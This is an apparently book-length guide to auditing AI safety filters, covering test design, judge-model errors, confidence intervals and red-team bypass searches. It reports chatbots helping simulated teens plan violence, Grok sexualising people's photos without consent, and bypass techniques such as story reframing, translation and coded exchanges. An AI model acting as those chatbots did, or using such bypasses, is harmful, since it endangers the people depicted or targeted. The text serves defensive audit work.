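In many audits, the provider can tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's because it created the auditor's account. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cannot do this. Special treatment may be open and useful, as when OpenAI stopped its system from banning AISI's testers. It may also be an accident, such as an old exemption that nobody removed. A dishonest provider could give known auditors a stricter filter.

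The simplest countermeasure is to run the same test from announced and unannounced accounts. Suppose 3 of 600 photographs fail on the announced accounts and 24 of 600 on the unannounced ones, which gives the rates of 0.5% and 4% mentioned earlier. If both groups had the same underlying failure rate, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Before suspecting favouritism, the auditor should check that the accounts had the same plan, country and app version, and that the tests ran at the same times.

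A provider can sometimes identify unannounced accounts. If every account uploads the same volunteers' photographs, the provider can recognise the files, so the auditor should divide the photographs between the groups at random. A new account that sends only prohibited requests will also attract attention. Mixing in ordinary edits and spreading the work over more accounts make the test more realistic, though they take longer. Senior managers or a regulator can authorise the unannounced accounts in advance without telling the engineers who run the filters.

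The auditor can then use the provider's logs to check whether the accounts had the same settings. During testing, the provider gives the auditor a hash of each day's log, which makes it hard to rewrite entries later. The auditor reveals the hidden accounts only when testing ends, then asks for their log entries, including the filter version, threshold and any restriction on the account. The auditor should compare these entries with those of the announced accounts and of a random sample of real customers, whose identities the provider can conceal.

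Regulators can use the same approach to check companies' own figures. In October 2026 Ofcom said it would check X's reported response times for suspected terrorist and hate content against its own tests. Ofcom's investigation had already found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check.

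## Testing the filters with a fixed set of requests

Once the auditor has confirmed which version of the system is running, the cheapest way to measure its filters is with a benchmark, a list of requests written in advance. Unlike a determined attacker, a benchmark does not adapt to the system's answers, and its results depend heavily on which requests it includes.

### Three kinds of request

| Kind | Example for the photo editor | Correct result |
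|---|---|---|
| Clearly prohibited | A realistic nude of a volunteer | No such picture reaches the user |
| Clearly permitted | The same volunteer in a red coat | The user gets the edit |
| Borderline | The same volunteer in a bikini | Whatever the scope statement implies |

Auditors use prohibited requests to measure the miss rate and permitted requests to measure the false block rate. Borderline requests show which edge cases the provider blocks in practice. For example, the photo editor's scope statement allows the bikini edit, but a strict filter may block it. The auditor should decide the correct result for each borderline request before testing, and report these results separately. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary edits and 20% of permitted borderline ones, its false block rate is 2.9% when a tenth of the permitted requests are borderline and 10.5% when half are. The 2% limit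 in the scope statement is therefore hard to interpret unless the statement also specifies the share of borderline requests.

Some prohibited requests would fail even without safeguards, for example because the wording is too garbled for the model to follow. Counting them as successful blocks makes the filters look more effective than they are. When Sharma and colleagues built a set of attacks on Anthropic's filters, they removed any that could not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Of the held-out attacks, 86% then succeeded against the normally trained model with no filters. In another of their tests, which used a random sample of prompts from the invited testers, only about 14% succeeded against a normally trained model, and about 16% even against the helpful-only model. The two tests also used different questions and grading rules, but the researchers think the second set's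 success rates were low because testers had reworded the questions until they meant something else.

Results also depend on which questions are asked. Anthropic gave its testers ten forbidden questions. Four of the testers' reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious user would need answered.

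The permitted requests in the test set should include both ordinary traffic and questions on the subjects closest to the prohibited ones. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, along with harmless chemistry questions from users and from science exams. Their filter targeted chemical weapons, and the increase in false blocks was more noticeable on the chemistry questions. A random sample alone would mostly have hidden this, since few people ask a chatbot about chemistry.

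### China's national standard

China has published minimum sizes and pass marks for such tests. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (February 2024) by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, promoting pornography, discrimination, unfair competition and using a person's likeness without permission.

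| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, which also calls for covering every language and medium the service supports and for updates at least once a month.

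The third bank is the best part of the design because a model that passed the second test by refusing everything sensitive would fail this one. Its questions cover sensitive but permitted subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health.

The main weakness is that the 90% mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A service could therefore pass this test with a useless output filter, or fail it even though its filters would have caught every bad answer. Under the standard, providers are also supposed to screen users' input with keywords, classifiers or other means. But the assessor checks this by reading technical documents, and the reference methods set no limit on the input filter's miss rate.

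An overall pass rate can also hide complete failure on one risk. The bank can have as few as 20 questions on the unauthorised use of a likeness, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 could contain only about ten. A service that failed all ten and nothing else would score 99%. An auditor of the photo editor would need hundreds of requests about that risk alone, and should report a separate rate for each category.

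### Languages and conversations

Testing three kinds of request in five languages, for both photographs and video, in single messages and in conversations, gives 60 combinations. At 50 requests per combination, the test would need 3,000 requests. The auditor can save work by running the full set in the main language and a smaller set in the others. The smaller set should consist of requests translated from the full set and checked by native speakers. If the service blocks 98% of the English requests and 85% of the same requests in Polish, language is the likely cause of the difference.

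Testing with single messages cannot show whether a filter detects a harmful purpose that develops over several turns. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. Researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and worked through 18 scenarios about planning violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that nine scenarios were set in the United States and nine in Ireland.

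Each conversation had four questions. The imaginary teenager first sounded disturbed, then asked about past attacks, and finally about targets and weapons, according to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*. The scenarios resembled real attacks, and the researchers added clues such as racist remarks or slang from misogynist forums, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Some of the last questions would have been unremarkable alone. A politician's office address, for example, is public, so a chatbot has a reason to withhold it only if it considers the earlier messages.

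Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers at the last two stages. About 75% of all answers gave practical help, and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% and Claude in 68%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα*. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of its answers, so it sometimes did so without refusing, if both figures cover the same answers.

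Meta AI's figure also depends on whether answers or scenarios are counted. Meta AI helped in 97% of answers but, according to The Indian Express, in all 18 scenarios. The scenario figure is more informative for a user who needs only one useful answer.

According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that it had introduced new models since the study. Google gave the same answer. This is a fair objection to using the results to describe the current ChatGPT, but it does not dispute what the researchers found in late 2025, and a new model is not evidence that the problems were fixed. OpenAI could have supported its objection by running the same 18 scenarios on the old and new models and publishing the results.

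Later tests give some reason for doubt. In October 2026, a watchdog group found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In November, Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) described another test with simulated children, by a group that appears to be CCDH, slightly misnamed. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers harmful, or 82% after the testers added simple bypasses. The test covered subjects such as self-harm, so its figures do not show whether ChatGPT had become better or worse at handling planned violence.

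Gizmodo called the CNN and CCDH findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to show that a chatbot often fails, but not to rank two chatbots whose scores differ by a few points. The news reports also mention no comparison conversations that the chatbots should have answered. The researchers could have asked the same final questions after a harmless opening, such as a request for help with a school essay on political violence. A chatbot that answered after this opening but refused when the user had seemed disturbed would have been using the context. One that refused both times would look just as safe in the published figures, but would be less useful.

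### What image filters can judge

A filter that receives only the finished picture can detect what is visible in it, such as nudity, blood or a weapon, but many rules depend on facts the picture doesn't show.

| Question | What the picture shows | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person nude? | Usually enough to decide | Nothing |
| Did the edit remove clothes? | Only the result | The uploaded photograph |
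| Is the person real? | A realistic face | The upload, or another known picture of the person |
| Is the person an adult? | Apparent age | Reliable evidence of age |
| Did the person agree? | Nothing | A record of consent |
| Did the scene happen? | Something plausible | Facts about the event |

Better training cannot enable a filter to detect consent. If two volunteers are identical twins and only one has agreed to a nude edit, the filter may receive almost the same pixels for both. The Chinese standard lists several risks of the same kind, including defamation and breaches of privacy.

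A filter without any record of consent can still meet the photo editor's scope statement by blocking every realistic nude. It would then also block nudes of invented adults and of people who had consented, which the EU ban allows. To permit those images, a service has to compare the result with the upload and ask for consent. The auditor should therefore include a nude of an invented adult and a nude edit with recorded consent among the permitted requests. If the service blocks both, the report should attribute this to the missing information and not to a badly trained classifier.

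Filters also misjudge visible content, so the borderline set should include images of breastfeeding, surgery, classical sculpture and skin-coloured clothing. The photographs should cover a range of skin tones, ages and body types, with separate results for each group, because a good average could hide poor results for some people.

Video needs its own tests. If a filter checks one frame per second and a prohibited image appears for a fifth of a second at a random moment, the filter has a 20% chance of checking a frame that contains it. A test set made up only of videos that show prohibited content throughout would not reveal this weakness.

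### One stage at a time, or the whole pipeline

Testing a stage alone can expose a weak filter like service A's in the earlier example. Input filters are easier to test this way because the test needs only requests. Testing an output filter requires prohibited outputs, which may be illegal to make or may be possible to produce only if someone first switches off the other safeguards.

A stage can also perform differently when tested alone. Some harmful answers look harmless without the question, for instance when the user and the model have agreed on a code. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's earlier output filter, which received only the answer, missed some of these. They replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. A test set containing only answers could not measure the benefit of this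 change.

Tests of the whole pipeline measure what users receive and can expose faults between stages, such as the programming error that kept sending text to Anthropic's testers after a flag. Cunningham and colleagues call end-to-end testing essential. The auditor of the photo editor should therefore measure the official failure rate on the whole pipeline and test single stages to explain it.

Adding stages one by one lets the auditor measure how much each stage reduces successful attacks, given the stages before it. In the random sample of testers' prompts that Sharma and colleagues used, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the trained model alone. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It may stop a larger or smaller share when it works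 alone, because the input filter had already removed most of the successful attacks.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of prohibited requests. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the same unusual wording or strange camera angle may confuse both. The general formula is:

> share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

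When two filters each miss 10% of prohibited requests in separate tests, 100 out of 1,000 such requests pass the first filter. If the second filter misses half of these, 50 get through, so the pair misses 5%. That is five times the 1% expected if the filters missed requests independently. Depending on how much their misses overlap, the pair could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%.

The auditor can't calculate the overlap between the two filters' misses from their separate miss rates. Measuring it requires the provider to run both filters on every test request, including those the first would normally stop, and to record both decisions.

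Two filters are more likely to share mistakes if the provider trained them from similar models on the same data. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on attacks by human testers. Two separate language models ranked the attacks more similarly than a language model and a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input. Although the probe was trained on the same kind of data, combining it with a small language model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and used less computation. An auditor should ask for this kind of comparison when a provider describes its safeguards as several independent layers.

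### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for filters of this kind. It trains its *Constitutional Classifiers* on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited subjects. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. Anthropic can respond to a new danger by changing the list, generating new examples and retraining the filters.

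| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | Over 95% of held-out attempts, against 14% for the model without filters | Not comparable, because the test set and measure changed |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | The filter flagged 0.05% of requests |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 3.5% of the cost of Anthropic's own version of the earlier filters |

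The 2025 test used 5,681 attacks built from methods and disguises that were not used to expand the training examples. This makes the 95% result more convincing than a score on familiar attacks. But the attacks concerned only ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test didn't measure how well the filters would handle other dangers.

For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues reported results on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The best probe, used without the language-model classifier, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. The remaining 98.6% can't be compared directly with the earlier blocked share of 95%, because it includes attempts that failed for other reasons, such as the model's own refusal. The researchers had not removed those attempts in advance.

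The more than sevenfold fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, may also overstate the improvement. The earlier figure represents only 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the 2025 sample, and those filters had different thresholds and training data. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more compute and resisted attacks less well.

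The saving in computing is much larger. The probe reuses calculations the main model has already made, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that needs more computing. If the earlier filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, 3.5% of that would add less than 1%. A provider can more easily run such a filter on every request, so an auditor should give less weight to the excuse that full coverage would cost too much.

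### When prohibited requests are rare

A filter can do well on a test set even if most of the requests it flags in real use are permitted. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is prohibited. The filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would flag 950 prohibited requests and about 50,000 permitted ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

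| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,945 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. On a test set of 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted requests, the same filter would produce 950 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 99.5% of its flags would be correct. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases; only the proportion of prohibited requests differs. If a provider quotes the share of correct flags from a balanced test set, that figure does not apply to its real traffic.

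The harm from false flags depends on what the service does next. If it only declines to make a picture, it inconveniences 49,995 people a day. If it bans the account, almost everyone it bans will be innocent. Having staff spend one minute checking each flag would take about 850 hours a day and require more than 100 people.

Reducing false flags raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching the last few prohibited requests does. If the filter caught all 1,000 prohibited requests but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, about 2% of its flags would be correct. If it kept its 95% catch rate and wrongly flagged only 0.05%, the share would rise to 16%. To measure a rate as low as 0.05%, the auditor needs many permitted requests, because a sample of 1,000 would produce an average of only half a false flag.

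### How a fixed set stops working

A test set loses value once the provider has seen it, and every request the auditor sends passes through the provider's servers. The auditor should therefore write more requests than the first test needs, divide them at random and keep one part in reserve. Suppose the provider has seen 400 prohibited requests from an earlier audit, and 8 of them now get through. If 36 of 400 reserved requests also get through, the filter has probably adapted to the known requests, and 9% is the better estimate of how often prohibited requests get through. The provider will then have had access to the reserved requests too, so the next audit needs new ones.

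Providers have good reasons to train on test questions. The Chinese standard suggests that they build a bank of questions that produce risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test again. This may make the model safer, but the standard does not require the bank to be separate from the one used to assess the service. If the two overlap, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

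Researchers can also tune a system to a test without training on it. Cunningham and colleagues combined classifiers in pairs, using the weights that worked best on the same test set they reported. This probably did little harm for the pairs that included the probe, since equal weights did almost as well. They chose attacks more carefully, using exchanges only from testers whose work had never entered the training data, so the classifiers could not benefit from having learned a tester's habits.

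Attacks also go out of date. Sharma and colleagues replayed old attacks against improved filters and found that fewer succeeded, but warned that the testers had not been targeting the new version. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced four of their eight target questions. Replacing questions keeps a test relevant but makes scores harder to compare, because the new questions may be easier or harder. To help with comparison, an auditor can keep some old requests in each new set, or run the new set on the old version if the provider has kept it. Neither method is a substitute for an adaptive search for new bypasses.

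Leaving permitted requests out of the set may do the most damage, because the test then cannot measure how often the filter refuses them. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, even though no one found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks. An improved version covering the same range of weapons refused about 1.7%, and fewer of the replayed attacks got past it.

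## Grading the outputs and calculating failure rates

An audit may produce thousands of answers or pictures, and someone has to decide which are failures. The grading method can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages, sent them to three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. A keyword check, which counted an answer as a failure if it contained no standard refusal phrase, gave a failure rate of 96.0%. A *judge model*, a language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, gave 2.7%.

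The researchers then read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal, but they gave the user nothing harmful either. The gap may be narrower for newer models, since the ones tested were small and mostly old.

### What counts as a failure

| Standard | Question for the grader | What the failure rate measures |
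|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the system do what the user asked, at least in part? | Whether the safeguards work |
| Accuracy and usability | Is the content correct and complete enough to use? | Whether the failures could help someone do harm |
| Added value | Does the output give the user more than a web search would? | How much the service adds to the existing danger |

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers about dangerous biology comply with the request, 20 are accurate and usable, and 3 go beyond what a web search gives. The failure rate is then 6%, 2% or 0.3%, depending on which of these counts as a failure.

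An audit of filters should normally use compliance as its main standard. A filter that lets through a wrong answer would probably let through a correct one if the provider installed a better model. Providers may object that this standard exaggerates the danger, which is a fair objection if the audit is meant to estimate harm. The auditor can grade the compliant answers again for accuracy and report both rates.

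Some grading rules fall between these standards. The judge model in the translation test followed a published rubric called StrongREJECT, which combines three judgements into a score from 0 to 1:

> score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a failure. But a detailed, confident and completely wrong answer could get full marks.

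The added value of the photo editor's output is rarely in doubt, because a web search cannot find a nude picture of someone who never posed for one. The scope statement already requires the picture to be realistic, which covers most of what "usable" means.

### Human graders

Written criteria should break the scope statement into questions that two people would answer the same way. For each edited photograph, the grader could ask whether it is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, whether the picture shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and whether the service recorded consent. The criteria also need examples of borderline pictures.

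*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, graded text answers on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. It counted any answer rated "partial compliance" or higher as harmful, even if the instructions in it would not work. Hired graders first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the graders' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

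Graders should work blind, because knowing where an output came from can influence them. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, graders did not know which model had produced an answer, which defence was active or what the judge model had decided. An auditor of the photo editor should also hide whether a picture came from an announced account and whether it was made before or after a repair.

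Two people should grade each output independently, with a third settling disagreements. The auditor should report how often the first two agreed, but raw agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. Two graders who each flagged a random 3% of the pictures would agree on about 94% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

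A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *SARSteer*, the human graders and the judge model agreed on 90.8% of 500 answers. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so kappa was 0.81.

Most people can tell whether a model complied, but it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer about biology is accurate. GAO used expert verification in its own testing. Specialists are expensive, so ordinary graders can first remove the refusals and irrelevant answers.

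### How often judge models are wrong

A judge model can grade far more outputs than people can, but its errors vary with the model and the style of the text. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used safety judges on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. They then had another model rewrite the answers as stories.

| Judge model | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | Safe answers wrongly flagged: original | Safe answers wrongly flagged: story |
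|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 answers of each kind, 2% is one answer, so small differences mean little. But HarmBench missed three times as many harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories, although human graders gave both versions the same labels. A bypass that asks the model for a story may therefore also make the judge less reliable.

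*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. The researchers attacked four open models, kept only the outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labelers considered 1,437 of these, or 22%, harmful (the paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

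Those judges would probably have done better on a normal mixture of outputs, because the selection left out the obvious refusals that the first judge had graded correctly. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. It is more worrying for auditors that combining judges didn't always help, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. OpenAI's practice of running its grader ten times on each image has a similar weakness, since repetition reduces random errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

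Changing the judge can also change the apparent strength of an attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found that one automated attack succeeded in 6% of cases with one judge and 88% with another. The judges were small models that also guided the attack while it ran, so a poor judge could weaken the attack as well as miscount its successes.

Davis and colleagues propose a method that breaks the judge's task into smaller steps. A model first reads only the answer and works out what request it would satisfy. It then compares this reconstruction with five similar decoys, one at a time, and chooses which is closer to the original request, or neither. The answer counts as a failure only if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. This reduced the range for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12. The method rarely mistook a refusal for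 a failure, but it missed many compliant answers, and the researchers warn against using it alone to certify a model as safe.

Judges don't always err in the same direction. In *SARSteer*, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. But *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested judges on human-rights violations, found that three of them missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, in one case by about twenty to one. One judge's own safety filter also disproportionately refused to grade violations. Dropping ungraded outputs from the count may therefore make the failure rate look too low, so people should grade them.

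### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The auditor estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of outputs graded by both the judge and people.

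If the judge flags 6% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the estimated true rate is 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. Among 1,000 outputs, about 34 would be real failures, and the judge would flag 31 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 966 acceptable outputs, so nearly half of its 60 flags would be wrong.

The result depends heavily on specificity, because most outputs are acceptable. If the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the same 6% of flags would imply a true rate of 1.2%. The auditor therefore needs many acceptable outputs in the calibration set. If the 6% comes from a test of 3,000 outputs, and the calibration set contains 100 acceptable outputs and 100 failures, the method that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 7%. With 1,000 acceptable outputs and 200 failures, the interval narrows to between 1.9% and 5.0%.

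Calibration sets in published work can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used the same correction for a judge that compared reviewers' comments. It estimated the judge's specificity at 96.8% from 94 pairs of comments, three of which the judge got wrong, and applied the estimate to 65,704 pairs. Its intervals account for the uncertainty in this estimate, but the paper acknowledges that the correction assumes the judge's error rates are the same across all pairs.

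That assumption is especially risky when an auditor compares a system before and after a repair. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two models on exam questions. In one subject, reusing one model's calibration for the other led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The correction also magnifies errors when the judge is poor, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If both are 54%, the correction multiplies an error in the observed rate by more than 12.

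A useless repair could look successful if it makes failures harder for the judge to detect. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 3.4%, but the repaired model writes in a more cautious tone and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. Using the old calibration, the auditor would report a fall to about 2.3%. People therefore need to grade a new calibration sample after each change to the system.

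When failures are rare, people can often check every output that the judge flags. If it flags 6% of 3,000 outputs, they have 180 to check. They should also check a random sample of the outputs it passed, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal the failures it missed.

### The Reuters test of Grok

Even perfect grading leaves sampling error, because a different set of requests would have given a somewhat different failure rate. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If the auditor repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

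The usual textbook formula works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. After a test with no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the auditor had proved that failures never happen. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

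> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

A test of Grok in January 2026 shows why the interval matters. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told it that the person had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the figures:

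| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 52% to 80% |

The failure rate fell by 14 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.1, meaning that if the true rate had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about one comparison in ten. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of 3. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that xAI had fixed anything, and Reuters said it could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each batch.

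The requests were also not a random sample of what Grok's users ask. The reporters invented the scenarios, used photographs of a small group and sometimes made several requests about the same person. The intervals account for chance but not for how the requests were chosen, so the 82% compliance rate may not hold for all such requests made to Grok in mid-January. The 74 failures in 98 requests are still strong evidence that the safeguards often failed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request that Reuters sent them.

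Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither. All 74 pictures would probably pass under the photo editor's scope statement, which covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. Of the 24 requests that did not produce a sexualised image of the person, only seven returned a message calling the request inappropriate. Others returned no reply, a generic error or a picture of a different person, so Reuters could not always tell why Grok had not complied.

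### When a test finds no failures

If a test finds no failures, the auditor can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after 3,000 requests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

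This upper limit assumes that the grader would have recognised any failure. If a judge model misses half of all failures, as ShieldGemma did on the original answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

An auditor who finds no failures needs about 300 photographs to test the photo editor against its 1% limit. One failure raises the number to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because a provider that could keep adding photographs until the result looked good would have a better chance of passing.

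A service that meets the standard can also fail a small test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of completing a test of 300 photographs with no failures, which it needs to pass. With 2,000 photographs, it could have up to 12 failures and still pass, and its chance of passing would rise to about 79%.

The bound also assumes that the requests are independent. If an auditor writes 30 versions of a request for each of 100 photographs, the filter may treat all 30 versions in nearly the same way. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent requests that would give equally precise results:

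> effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of related requests in each group, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a ρ of 0.3, the 3,000 requests are equivalent to about 310 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If ρ were 1, the auditor would have 100 independent results and a limit of 3%.

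*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, in real benchmarks, allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error, a measure of sampling error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample. An auditor can get more information from the same number of requests by using more photographs and fewer versions of each request.

### Repeated attempts

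Even a 0.5% chance of success per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success over 200 independent attempts, by the same formula that gave 33% for 20 attempts at 2%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by sending each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2, an old open model. In their main test, which used the original requests without any bypass, the judge model had found no failures. With 100 tries per request, it found at least one failure for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so part of the increase may have come from the judge's mistakes.

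The formula for repeated attempts can also overstate the risk. If half of the photographs have a 1% chance of failure per attempt and the other half never fail, the average is still 0.5%. After 200 attempts, about 43% of the photographs would have produced at least one failure, while the formula gives 63%.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues first found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points. When they allowed both the same maximum number of answers, which also meant changing how the leading attack searched, that attack trailed by 50 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before testing and reporting both the per-attempt and cumulative rates. The auditor should also state whether testing stopped after the first success, since stopping early leaves fewer attempts for calculating the per-attempt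 rate.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Under the photo editor's scope statement, a photograph fails if any of 20 attempts succeeds. If its errors were independent, a judge model with 97% specificity would wrongly flag at least one of 20 acceptable pictures about 46% of the time. A service that never produced a prohibited picture would then appear to fail on nearly half the photographs, so people need to confirm the flagged pictures before the auditor counts a photograph as a failure.

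## Searching for ways past the filters

A determined user adapts, dropping wordings that fail and refining those that nearly work. Red-teamers imitate this user by searching for a bypass rather than testing a fixed sample of requests.

The share of requests that succeed during a search is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 prohibited requests. The chatbot blocks 299, but the last one gets through using a method that works on almost any question. The tester's success rate was 0.3%, yet anyone who copies the method will succeed nearly every time. If a tester finds nothing, the filters may be strong, or the tester may have lacked skill, time or access. An auditor should therefore report the tester's skill, time and access alongside the result.

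### Designing the search

Who should do the testing depends on the kind of user the scope statement assumes. Testers with ordinary computer skills can show what most users could achieve, and they should be free to use published methods. Experts find more bypasses but are scarce and expensive. Software can try thousands of requests overnight, though a judge model then has to classify each attempt as a success or failure. Researchers have shown that automated attacks can defeat classifiers in deployed commercial systems.

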